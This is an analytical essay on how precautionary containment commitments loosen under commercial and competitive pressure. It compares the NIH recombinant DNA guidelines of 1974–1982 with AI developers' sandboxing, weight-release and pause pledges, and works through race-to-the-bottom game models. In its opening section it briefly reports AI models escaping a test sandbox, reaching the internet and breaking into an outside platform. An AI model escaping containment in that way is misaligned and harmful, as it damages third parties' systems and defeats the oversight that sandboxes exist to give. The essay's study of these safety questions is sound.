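# How precautionary containment commitments weaken under commercial and competitive pressure: recombinant DNA and AI

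## What containment commitments are, and how to tell learning from erosion

A containment commitment is a promise by a technology's developers, or by a whole profession, to limit where the technology can act, who can have it, or how far they will develop it. Developers tend to make such promises before anyone has come to harm, when their knowledge of the hazard is still mostly theoretical. Molecular biologists made several in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which is DNA assembled from the genes of different organisms, and AI companies have made others since 2019. Some of these promises later loosened because the hazard turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and others because keeping them cost too much. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which happened.

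### Isolating the work, restricting the product, promising to stop

Containment in its most literal sense means keeping something behind a barrier. In recombinant DNA research, that was usually a bacterium. Bacteria carry most of their genes on one large chromosome, but many also carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves independently and sometimes pass from one cell to another. A biologist can cut a plasmid open, splice in a gene from a different species, close the ring and return it to a bacterium, whose descendants then carry the foreign gene. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that lives in the human gut. K-12 was convenient but a little alarming, because a strain that could settle in the gut might carry a toxin gene or a piece of a tumor virus there. Decades in culture dishes had left K-12 poorly suited to life in an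 intestine, but biologists still had to measure how poorly. The rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 relied on both physical barriers in the laboratory and the frailty of the host.

AI containment means isolating a program. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to run programs, edit files and, if it has a connection, use the internet. Companies test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no route to other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

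A developer can also restrict who gets the result without restricting the work itself. For AI, this means controlling access to the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can sell access to the model, monitor how customers use it and withdraw it. Once the company publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, it cannot take them back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was then releasing in stages and sharing with a few research partners because of safety and security concerns.

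A company that promises to stop is making a commitment about work that nobody has done yet. It names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, and promises to halt or add safeguards when a model reaches it. According to Nolan, OpenAI's safety policy calls its top risk tier "critical", and OpenAI has promised to halt development at that level until stronger controls are ready. Such promises have wide support in the abstract. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that laboratories should pause in that situation.

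These arrangements fail differently. A leak from a laboratory or a sandbox may leave an incident that somebody can investigate. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A change of wording in a policy document can weaken a promise to stop long before anyone reaches the threshold, and an outsider may have only the new text to go on.

### Why a precaution loosens

Relaxation means any loosening of a precaution, whatever the reason. Erosion is relaxation that comes mainly from cost, deadlines or rivals rather than from new evidence about the hazard. Neither term implies that the change was wise or unwise. A firm may be right to drop an expensive precaution against a trivial danger, and a committee may be wrong to loosen a precaution because it misinterprets good evidence.

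Loosening a commitment is easiest to defend when the hazard proves smaller than expected. If a bacterium dies out quickly in the gut, a rule that assumed it would thrive has lost part of its purpose, and keeping that part only slows research. Costs can also rise even if the hazard doesn't change. Requiring a sealed laboratory may once have delayed a few academic experiments, but it becomes much more expensive when there is a drug to sell. Or rivals may decline to follow the rule, and the careful developer then pays for a protection that the public does not get.

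Habit is harder to spot. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group repeatedly departs from its own safety rule and comes to accept this because no disaster has followed. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers knew of problems with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the launch of January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven crew members died.

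In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan treats the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules, but she found from the records that the organization had followed its decision procedure consistently. After each flight, reviewers compared the state of the joints with what they had accepted the time before, rather than with the original standard, so the limit moved a little at every review. Vaughan writes that engineers and managers could "carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*).

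Relaxations are awkward to judge because the people inside thought they were learning. Each safe return looked like evidence, but it was weak evidence. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If every launch had carried a one in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, there would still have been about a 38 percent chance of the first 24 all returning safely. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory with no known escapes, or to a sandbox that no agent has yet left. A disaster does not reliably end the habit, either. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing, and Columbia Magazine notes that the findings of the investigation board, on which Vaughan sat, echoed those on Challenger.

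### The race argument

Habituation can happen to a developer with no competitors, but the argument about rivals requires at least two developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal version of that argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

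Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and that capabilities range from 0 to *μ*. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is how much it cares about beating the others. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* (with *n* teams) where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1. With *e* and *μ* both set at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, rising to 80 percent with five teams. If the two teams care half as much about beating each other, both take full precautions.

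Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might get there through a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others, then slightly more, until none can gain by a further change. No team has to intend the end point. This resembles the shuttle reviews, where the reference point also kept moving, but here the reference point is the rivals' conduct.

Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, describe the problem as one between companies. Each company would prefer that all of them develop carefully, but each is tempted to go faster than the rest. In an example with two firms, A and B must each decide whether to delay a product for more safety work or race ahead. The table gives A's payoff first.

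| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and by symmetry for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by delaying. Trusting B more does not change A's choice. If A thinks that B will delay with probability *p*, delaying is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is 1 more for any value of *p*.

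If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races, the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, and each firm gets −1 when both race. Each firm then does better by delaying, whether the other delays (3 rather than 2) or races (0 rather than −1). Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if it were certain. If the regulator catches only some racers, it must catch more than half of them for a penalty of 2 to work. Askell and colleagues make a related point about self-regulation, suggesting that the nuclear power industry's inspection body has done better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose real sanctions.

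Without a regulator, each firm could promise to delay only if the other verifiably does. Suppose each firm either makes this promise or races. If both promise, both delay and get 3. If only one promises, it races too and gets 1, the same as if it had never promised. The promise removes the risk of delaying alone and getting 0, so a firm loses nothing by making it. But it achieves nothing until the other firm makes it too, and both racing remains a stable outcome, unlike under the penalty. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic made a conditional pledge of this kind, to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

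The word "verifiably" is important because a firm that makes the promise and races in secret gets 4 if nobody notices. If the other firm notices at once and races in reply, the cheating firm gets 1. If the probability of escaping notice is *u*, cheating is worth 1 + 3*u* on average, which is more than the 3 from keeping the promise only when *u* is above two thirds. On these numbers, even rather poor verification would be enough to deter cheating, but only because the example assumes that any detection is immediate.

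The table assumes a temptation to race, so it cannot show that real firms face one. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they point out that latecomers sometimes do better because they can build on the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation. Drug companies also hurry to market without a general collapse in safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for the company itself. Firms also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other's bad faith later. Still, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes a situation much like the one in the table, referring to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their claim may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that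 would rather not slow down.

A large enough hazard can give a firm reason to delay if it expects its rival to delay too. Suppose that a disaster caused by one firm's haste would ruin that firm as well, and that this risk cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. For simplicity, the other payoffs stay the same. If B delays, A now does better to delay (3 against 2); if B races, A still does better to race (1 against 0). A's choice therefore depends on how far it trusts B, and A should delay if it thinks B is more likely than not to delay. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions like these in a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligent AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They compare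 two possible equilibria, racing and pacing (holding development back so that safety can keep up). Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, both are at middling risk, and only pacing is at high risk.

Evidence that a hazard is smaller than assumed is a sound reason to relax a precaution. It also makes racing more attractive, which gives competing firms a motive to find the evidence convincing.

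The models give different results on openness. In the two-team race above, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once each team learns its own capability, or every team's. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. I think the results differ because of timing.

In the 2013 model, the teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the temptation to cut corners. The situation is different when firms can watch and respond to each other over time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead if the others are slow to notice. A promise to delay only if the other firm verifiably delays too belongs to this second situation.

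### Five questions for each case

Evidence, cost, rivalry and habit can all influence a single decision, and developers rarely record which of them decided the outcome. Five questions help to separate these influences, though no single answer is conclusive.

1. Did new evidence about the hazard come before the change? Findings that arrive afterwards may vindicate a decision, but they cannot have been the reason for it. A longer run without accidents counts as new evidence only weakly, for the reason the shuttle flights illustrate.

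2. Did the evidence bear on this precaution? Proof that K-12 fares badly in the gut is a reason to relax rules for K-12, and a much poorer reason to relax them for a hardier microbe. In the same way, a model's good record of refusing harmful requests from users is little help in judging whether its sandbox will hold.

3. Who decided? At Morton Thiokol the engineers who understood the seals advised against the launch, and managers with a customer to satisfy overruled them. A decision by people who gain from speed deserves a closer look than the same decision by people who do not.

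4. Did the change coincide with a commercial deadline? Companies nearly always have some deadline in view, so a coincidence proves little. It weighs more when the developer had held the relevant evidence for a long time and acted on it only as a launch or a rival's product approached.

5. Did another safeguard replace the old one? A developer may swap a physical barrier for a weakened organism, or a refusal to release a model for close monitoring of its users. The substitute has to guard against the same failure: monitoring can catch a customer who misuses a model on the company's servers, but it does nothing about a copy of the weights on someone else's.

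## Laboratory rules for recombinant DNA, 1974–1982

Biologists who wanted to use recombinant DNA were the first to ask for limits on it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and was considering putting the product into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object that this bacterium grows in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for turning the scientists' later promises into rules.

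One laboratory's doubts became a concern for the whole field in 1972, when biologists found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA. These ends will join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme, so many laboratories could now do splicing, which had been slow, specialist work. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible dangers, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

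### A pause with two ways out

The committee responded with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: building plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to stop, experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request might prevent some worthwhile experiments from ever happening.

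The pause restricted some of the signatories' own work, since Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who both signed, had been building plasmids with antibiotic resistance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments already under way and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for stricter limits. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium.

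Berg and his colleagues had proposed a moratorium until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition allowed the moratorium to end before anyone had measured the danger, which is more or less what happened. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months.

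The measured hazards had not changed much. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, did present experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect properly on such findings. Few participants had any background in infectious disease. When Anderson asked the members of one drafting panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

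The meeting agreed to go ahead mostly because of a new safeguard. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria, plasmids and viruses too feeble to survive if they escaped. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Evidence was not the only reason for the caution at Asilomar, or for the later relaxations.

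On the last morning the organizers put a provisional statement to a vote. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen, who protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The next day the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the 1976 rules worked

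The RAC spent most of 1975 drafting the NIH Guidelines, and Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before he issued them on June 23, 1976. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH set containment high at the start because the hazards were conjectural, and meant to change it only when "substantial relevant information" justified doing so. NIH promised a review at least once a year but laid down no procedure for making changes.

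Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2, workers did certain operations inside safety cabinets. A P3 laboratory drew air inward, as though the room were a giant hood. In the few P4 laboratories that existed, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets surrounded by further barriers.

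Biological containment had three levels, based on the host bacterium and the plasmid or virus that carried the foreign DNA. Ordinary E. coli K-12 with an approved carrier was EK1. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the host or the carrier and show by laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would preserve a gene on the carrier outside special laboratory conditions. For EK3, they also had to confirm this in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

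The EK2 standard gave more protection in small accidents than with large volumes of culture. If a worker swallowed a thousand bacteria, the expected number of survivors would be 0.00001. But a liter of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, and the standard would allow 10,000 of them to survive. This is one reason NIH wanted physical and biological barriers used together.

In 1976, a biologist looking for a chicken gene would usually run a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting all the chicken's DNA into fragments, splicing them into plasmids, putting the plasmids into bacteria and searching the resulting colonies for the right one. Because nobody knew what else was among the fragments, NIH treated the mixture as more hazardous than a single known gene and required P3 with EK2 for bird DNA. A biologist who first purified the fragment to 99 percent and had evidence that it carried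 no harmful genes could lower either barrier one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the biologist had isolated the right colony, characterized it thoroughly and found no sign of harmful genes, P2 with EK1 was enough.

The levels for other sources of DNA were based on the theory that the closer an animal was to humans, the more likely its DNA was to contain a virus that could infect them or a gene that could work in them. A shotgun experiment with frog DNA required P2 with EK2, or only P2 with EK1 if the DNA came from embryos, which are less likely to carry viruses. Primate DNA required P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 system existed, so in practice anyone doing shotgun experiments with human DNA needed a P4 laboratory.

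NIH banned some experiments outright because it judged the consequences of a failure too grave even under P4 containment. Biologists could not use DNA from certain tumor viruses or from the more dangerous disease organisms, such as those that cause smallpox, yellow fever and Lassa fever. They could not clone genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum, make a plant disease more virulent or give it new hosts, or spread drug resistance that might make a treatment less effective. NIH also forbade the release of altered organisms outdoors and limited the volume of cultures that made harmful products. A scientist applying for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazard and name the containment level, a local committee certified the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the scientist's assessment. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of the grant, so they were binding only on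 federally funded work.

### What the evidence covered

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written in 1979, Fredrickson conceded Ephraim Anderson's earlier complaint. He wrote that within six months the rules clearly needed revision, and that the molecular biologists who drafted them had lacked advice from experts on infection. A working group at Asilomar had listed three ways in which DNA from a higher organism might do harm once it was in a bacterium. A gene might function there and make a toxic product, the DNA might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places, or the DNA might itself get into an animal or plant and change its cells. Over the next four years, much more evidence accumulated on some of these possibilities than on others.

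It was strongest on the second, that K-12 might turn into something dangerous. Curtiss spent much of 1975 and 1976 building a weakened version of K-12 named χ1776. He added mutations until the bacterium depended on nutrients that laboratories supply but nature mostly does not, and until bile and sunlight readily killed it. By January 1977, NIH had certified χ1776 for EK2 work with two plasmids. During this work Curtiss changed his mind about the whole subject. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson to explain why he now regarded experiments with K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to ease the requirements for them (Curtiss 1977).

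He was a persuasive witness because he had asked for more restrictions than Berg did in 1974. But his tests of χ1776 showed mainly that χ1776 was frail, so the case for relaxing the rules on ordinary K-12, which is hardier, needed other support. Singer notes that ordinary K-12 does not settle in a normal bowel but does pass through alive, and that antibiotics or some digestive disorders can improve its chances of settling.

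Much of that support came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in gut infections reviewed old and new findings. In some of the experiments behind these findings, researchers had given K-12 genes that help other gut bacteria cause disease, and the strain had still failed to cause it. If known virulence genes could not turn K-12 into a pathogen, a random piece of chicken DNA was very unlikely to. Talbot reports a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot convert it into a pathogen. Four years earlier, Fredrickson had said only that K-12 was unlikely to become an *epidemic* pathogen. That is a considerably weaker claim, because a bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still harm the person who swallows it or pass its plasmid to a hardier bacterium in the gut. The 1976 rules already required plasmids that cannot promote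 their own transfer, and researchers usually detected no transfer in tests that imitated natural conditions. But the results depended on the plasmid, and Singer acknowledged that relevant data were missing.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the third possibility, that viral DNA might leave the bacterium and infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in newborn rodents and does not appear to infect people. It infects mice so easily that even a small amount of working virus escaping from the bacteria should produce detectable antibodies in the animals' blood. This was the second type of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to postpone, and Rowe and Martin did it in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They put the complete viral DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection.

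Mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), helps to explain why. It tested the DNA without bacteria and found that, when injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than whole virus. An injection of 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was still enough to infect a mouse, but mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, stayed uninfected. This was reassuring for laboratory workers, whose most likely exposure is by mouth.

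The exception came when the researchers joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end. This DNA, and the bacterial viruses that carried it, could infect some mice when injected. Critics cited this as proof that cloning could open a new, though inefficient, route of infection. Defenders answered that the whole virus was far more infectious and that laboratories handled it every day with modest precautions. Both sides were right about the data, but the tests covered only one virus and had no bearing on what a toxin gene might do.

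That left the first possibility, a bacterium that makes something harmful. The main reassurance came from the discovery in 1977 that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches, now called introns, that the cell must cut out of the RNA copy before using it to make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so most animal genes that land in *E. coli* in a shotgun experiment cannot produce a working protein. This was reassuring about accidents, but much less so about genes deliberately designed to work in bacteria. In the same year researchers got *E. coli* to make somatostatin, a human hormone, from a gene they had synthesized without introns, and insulin and growth hormone followed. Whether K-12 could start an epidemic had little bearing on whether it could harm someone by making a hormone in their gut.

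Another argument was that the worry about novelty was mistaken. In 1977 Cohen and his colleague Shing Chang reported that bacteria could perform this kind of recombination themselves. They treated *E. coli* cells that made the EcoRI enzyme so that the cells would take up loose DNA, and showed that the cells could cut and join DNA fragments internally, including fragments of animal DNA. Cohen concluded that the molecules biologists built in test tubes were products of a process that also happens in nature.

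The experiment showed that living cells can join DNA fragments. It did not show how often they do so outside a laboratory, because Chang and Cohen had supplied the enzyme, the prepared cells and the fragments. A combination that already occurs in nature may still be dangerous, as the cholera bacterium is. A rare natural recombinant also generally has to compete with its neighbors to survive, whereas biologists grow the ones they want by the billion. The finding was useful evidence against the claim that recombinant DNA crosses a barrier never crossed in nature, but it did very little to settle which containment level a particular experiment needed.

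### The revisions from 1978 to 1981

The RAC started rewriting the rules in January 1977 and published a proposal that September. NIH then took another fifteen months to adopt a final version. Fredrickson describes the Guidelines as practically frozen for two and a half years. Federal law required an environmental impact statement, environmental groups went to court, Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, and the health department held a further hearing. NIH had not written a revision procedure into the 1976 rules. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, suggested in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people may therefore have treated proposed changes almost as violations.

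The revised Guidelines came out on December 22, 1978, and took effect on January 2, 1979. NIH exempted the experiments it considered least hazardous and lowered the containment level for most others, including much of the work with K-12 and with viral DNA. The RAC, which had begun as 14 scientists and added two lay members in 1976, grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution. Anyone could propose a change, and after at least 30 days of public notice the RAC would debate it in an open meeting and vote.

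Under that procedure, the rules changed every few months. In September 1979 the RAC voted to exempt K-12 experiments entirely. Fredrickson, who had the final decision, instead moved most of them down to P1 with ordinary K-12 in January 1980 and let many scientists notify only their local committee rather than NIH. This was the largest single relaxation in practice, because about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12 as the host (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). NIH lowered the levels for additional hosts in November 1980, and in July 1981 it granted the full exemption for K-12 and a few other host systems.

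NIH extended the relaxed rules to other hosts, such as baker's yeast and a soil bacterium, which had not been examined at Falmouth. NIH could reasonably rely on those organisms' long histories in laboratories and industry, but that was a separate argument from the one made at Falmouth.

### Did the evidence come first?

Fredrickson, Talbot and Walters all describe scientists who faced a risk they could not estimate, took precautions, and relaxed them as they learned more. On this reading, the main fault was that this took too long. Walters says the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most, and he reports that by early 1979 Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

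Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, disputes this. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests, including those of governments, corporations and scientists, settled the issue, rather than the solution of the technical problems. In her earlier book, *Molecular Politics*, she calls this "the politics of risk assessment" and examines three meetings: one at Bethesda in August 1976, the Falmouth workshop, and one on viral DNA at Ascot, England, in January 1978. She criticizes participants in the first two for concentrating on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, the danger that was easiest to rule out and that most frightened the public. Some of them had raised other dangers, such as the transfer of plasmids to hardier bacteria, but the message that reached policymakers largely omitted these.

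Fredrickson was defending his own decisions, and Wright had opposed them. The National Library of Medicine's *Green Diary, 1979* (1979) lists a letter from her to the health secretary, Patricia Harris, from the year of the argument over exempting K-12. Because both were involved in the dispute, the dates are a better test than either account.

For K-12, the order of events mostly supports Fredrickson's account. The Falmouth workshop took place in June 1977, eighteen months before NIH substantially relaxed its rules. Some of the evidence was older than the rules, since Anderson and Smith had presented theirs at Asilomar. Between 1975 and 1977 the data changed, and so did the people interpreting them, as specialists in gut infections joined the discussion. That counts as learning, though not quite the kind that "new evidence" suggests. The RAC may not have been waiting to be convinced, however,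 because it had been drafting its revision for months before the workshop.

Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, summarized its conclusion in a letter to Fredrickson on July 14, 1977. Ten days later the *New York Times* carried an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The papers came out in 1978, so for some months outsiders knew the conclusion but had not seen the data behind it.

The dates support Wright's account on viral DNA. NIH lowered containment for it in December 1978 on the advice of the Ascot meeting and other expert discussions. Rowe and Martin's results from the polyoma experiment, which was designed to check the experts' reasoning, came out in March 1979. Opponents of the research were partly responsible for the delay, because one of them had sued to stop the experiment and a court refused the request only in March 1978.

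The wider program of measurement came even later. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues had asked NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards. Talbot dates NIH's first proposed plan for such a program to April 1979, nearly five years after the request and more than three months after the first big relaxation took effect. NIH held its risk assessment workshop in April 1980, when most K-12 work was already at P1. This sequence fits poorly with the idea that each relaxation waited for the hazard studies, though it would not have troubled someone who thought the ordinary scientific evidence on K-12 was ample.

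Wright is right that the choice of hazards was narrow. The evidence on K-12 turning into a pathogen was good, the evidence on escaping viral DNA was fair but came late, and the evidence on bacteria engineered to make active substances was thin. NIH kept special controls on the most dangerous of these substances, such as potent toxins. For hormones and similar products, it relied largely on the frailty of the host and the small amounts involved.

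Later experience has supported the relaxations more than the critics. Talbot wrote that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. A million trials without an accident are much stronger evidence of safety than 24 shuttle flights without one. If each of a million clones had the same independent chance of causing noticeable harm, and none did, that chance is very probably below three in a million. The calculation assumes that somebody could have noticed the harm, and it doesn't cover the banned experiments, since nobody was doing them. Most of the clones were also made too late to have been the reason for the 1978 decision.

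Walters mentions that many industrialized countries relaxed their controls at about the same time. This timing fits the learning account, since scientists everywhere were reading the same papers, but Wright's account would also predict it, because governments everywhere were watching the same competitors.

### Whether to make the rules voluntary

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter and helped organize Asilomar, joined Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, in proposing that the Guidelines become a voluntary code of practice. Most experiments would have dropped to the lowest level of physical containment. The banned experiments would have stayed banned, but NIH would no longer have punished anyone for breaking the rules. Baltimore and Campbell argued that several years of work had revealed no hazard peculiar to recombinant DNA and that the remaining paperwork protected nobody.

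The RAC discussed the proposal in April 1981 and referred it to a working group under Susan Gottesman, a molecular biologist at NIH. The group agreed that the rules needed simplifying and suggested dropping the detailed requirements for the membership of local committees, but it did not agree that the rules should be voluntary. In September Baltimore proposed a compromise, which the RAC modified and published for comment in December. That version would also have removed the prohibitions, leaving only warnings against cloning toxin genes or introducing new drug resistance. Three days later Gottesman proposed an alternative based on a written evaluation of the remaining risks. It kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of certain experiments. The RAC backed her proposal by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982, and NIH's acting director adopted it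 that April.

The rules stayed mandatory partly for technical reasons. Evidence about K-12 could not show that work with a potent toxin gene or a dangerous virus was safe, and a scientist who misjudged such a case would endanger other people. The other reasons were political. According to Walters, both Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the RAC, had resisted calls to abolish the committee because it could advise scientists and also reassure the public and policymakers. Several cities, and the states of New York and Maryland, had written their own laws on recombinant DNA, some based on the NIH Guidelines. If NIH had made its rules optional, more cities and states might have written stricter ones, and scientists who disliked federal paperwork had reason to fear a different set of requirements in each state.

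The mandatory rules that survived were much lighter than those of 1976, as the search for a chicken gene in K-12 shows.

| | June 1976 | April 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | P3: safety cabinets, inward air flow, restricted entry | P1 recommended: ordinary good practice |
| Host bacterium | EK2: certified weakened strain such as χ1776 | Ordinary K-12 |
| Plasmid | Certified for use with that strain | One that cannot promote its own transfer |
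| Review | Local committee certified the facilities; NIH reviewers checked the hazard estimate | None for exempt work |

The containment required for the experiment had dropped by two physical levels and one biological level before the rules stopped covering the experiment altogether. They could have kept P1 as a requirement, as Fredrickson had in 1980. Removing it made little difference in the laboratory, since a competent microbiologist would follow P1 practices anyway, but researchers no longer had to tell a local committee about the work.

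Experiments that NIH had once banned, such as cloning the genes for the most potent toxins, were now allowed with approval from both the local committee and NIH. In June 1982 the RAC declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 international convention already covered it. Twenty years later, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* still listed the K-12 strain as exempt and recommended the lowest level of containment, with exceptions for work such as large cultures and genes from dangerous organisms.

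## Congress, lobbying and company laboratories, 1976–1983

NIH enforced its Guidelines by withholding grants, so they did not bind a company that paid for its own research. Such a company could legally run, in an ordinary laboratory, an experiment for which a university biologist needed P4 containment. This had hardly mattered in 1974, when nearly everyone who spliced genes worked at a university or a government institute. But in April 1976, two months before NIH issued the Guidelines, Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA.

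NIH had no legal authority to regulate anybody and too few staff to monitor even its own grantees (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Some critics complained that the draft Guidelines would not cover privately funded research (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

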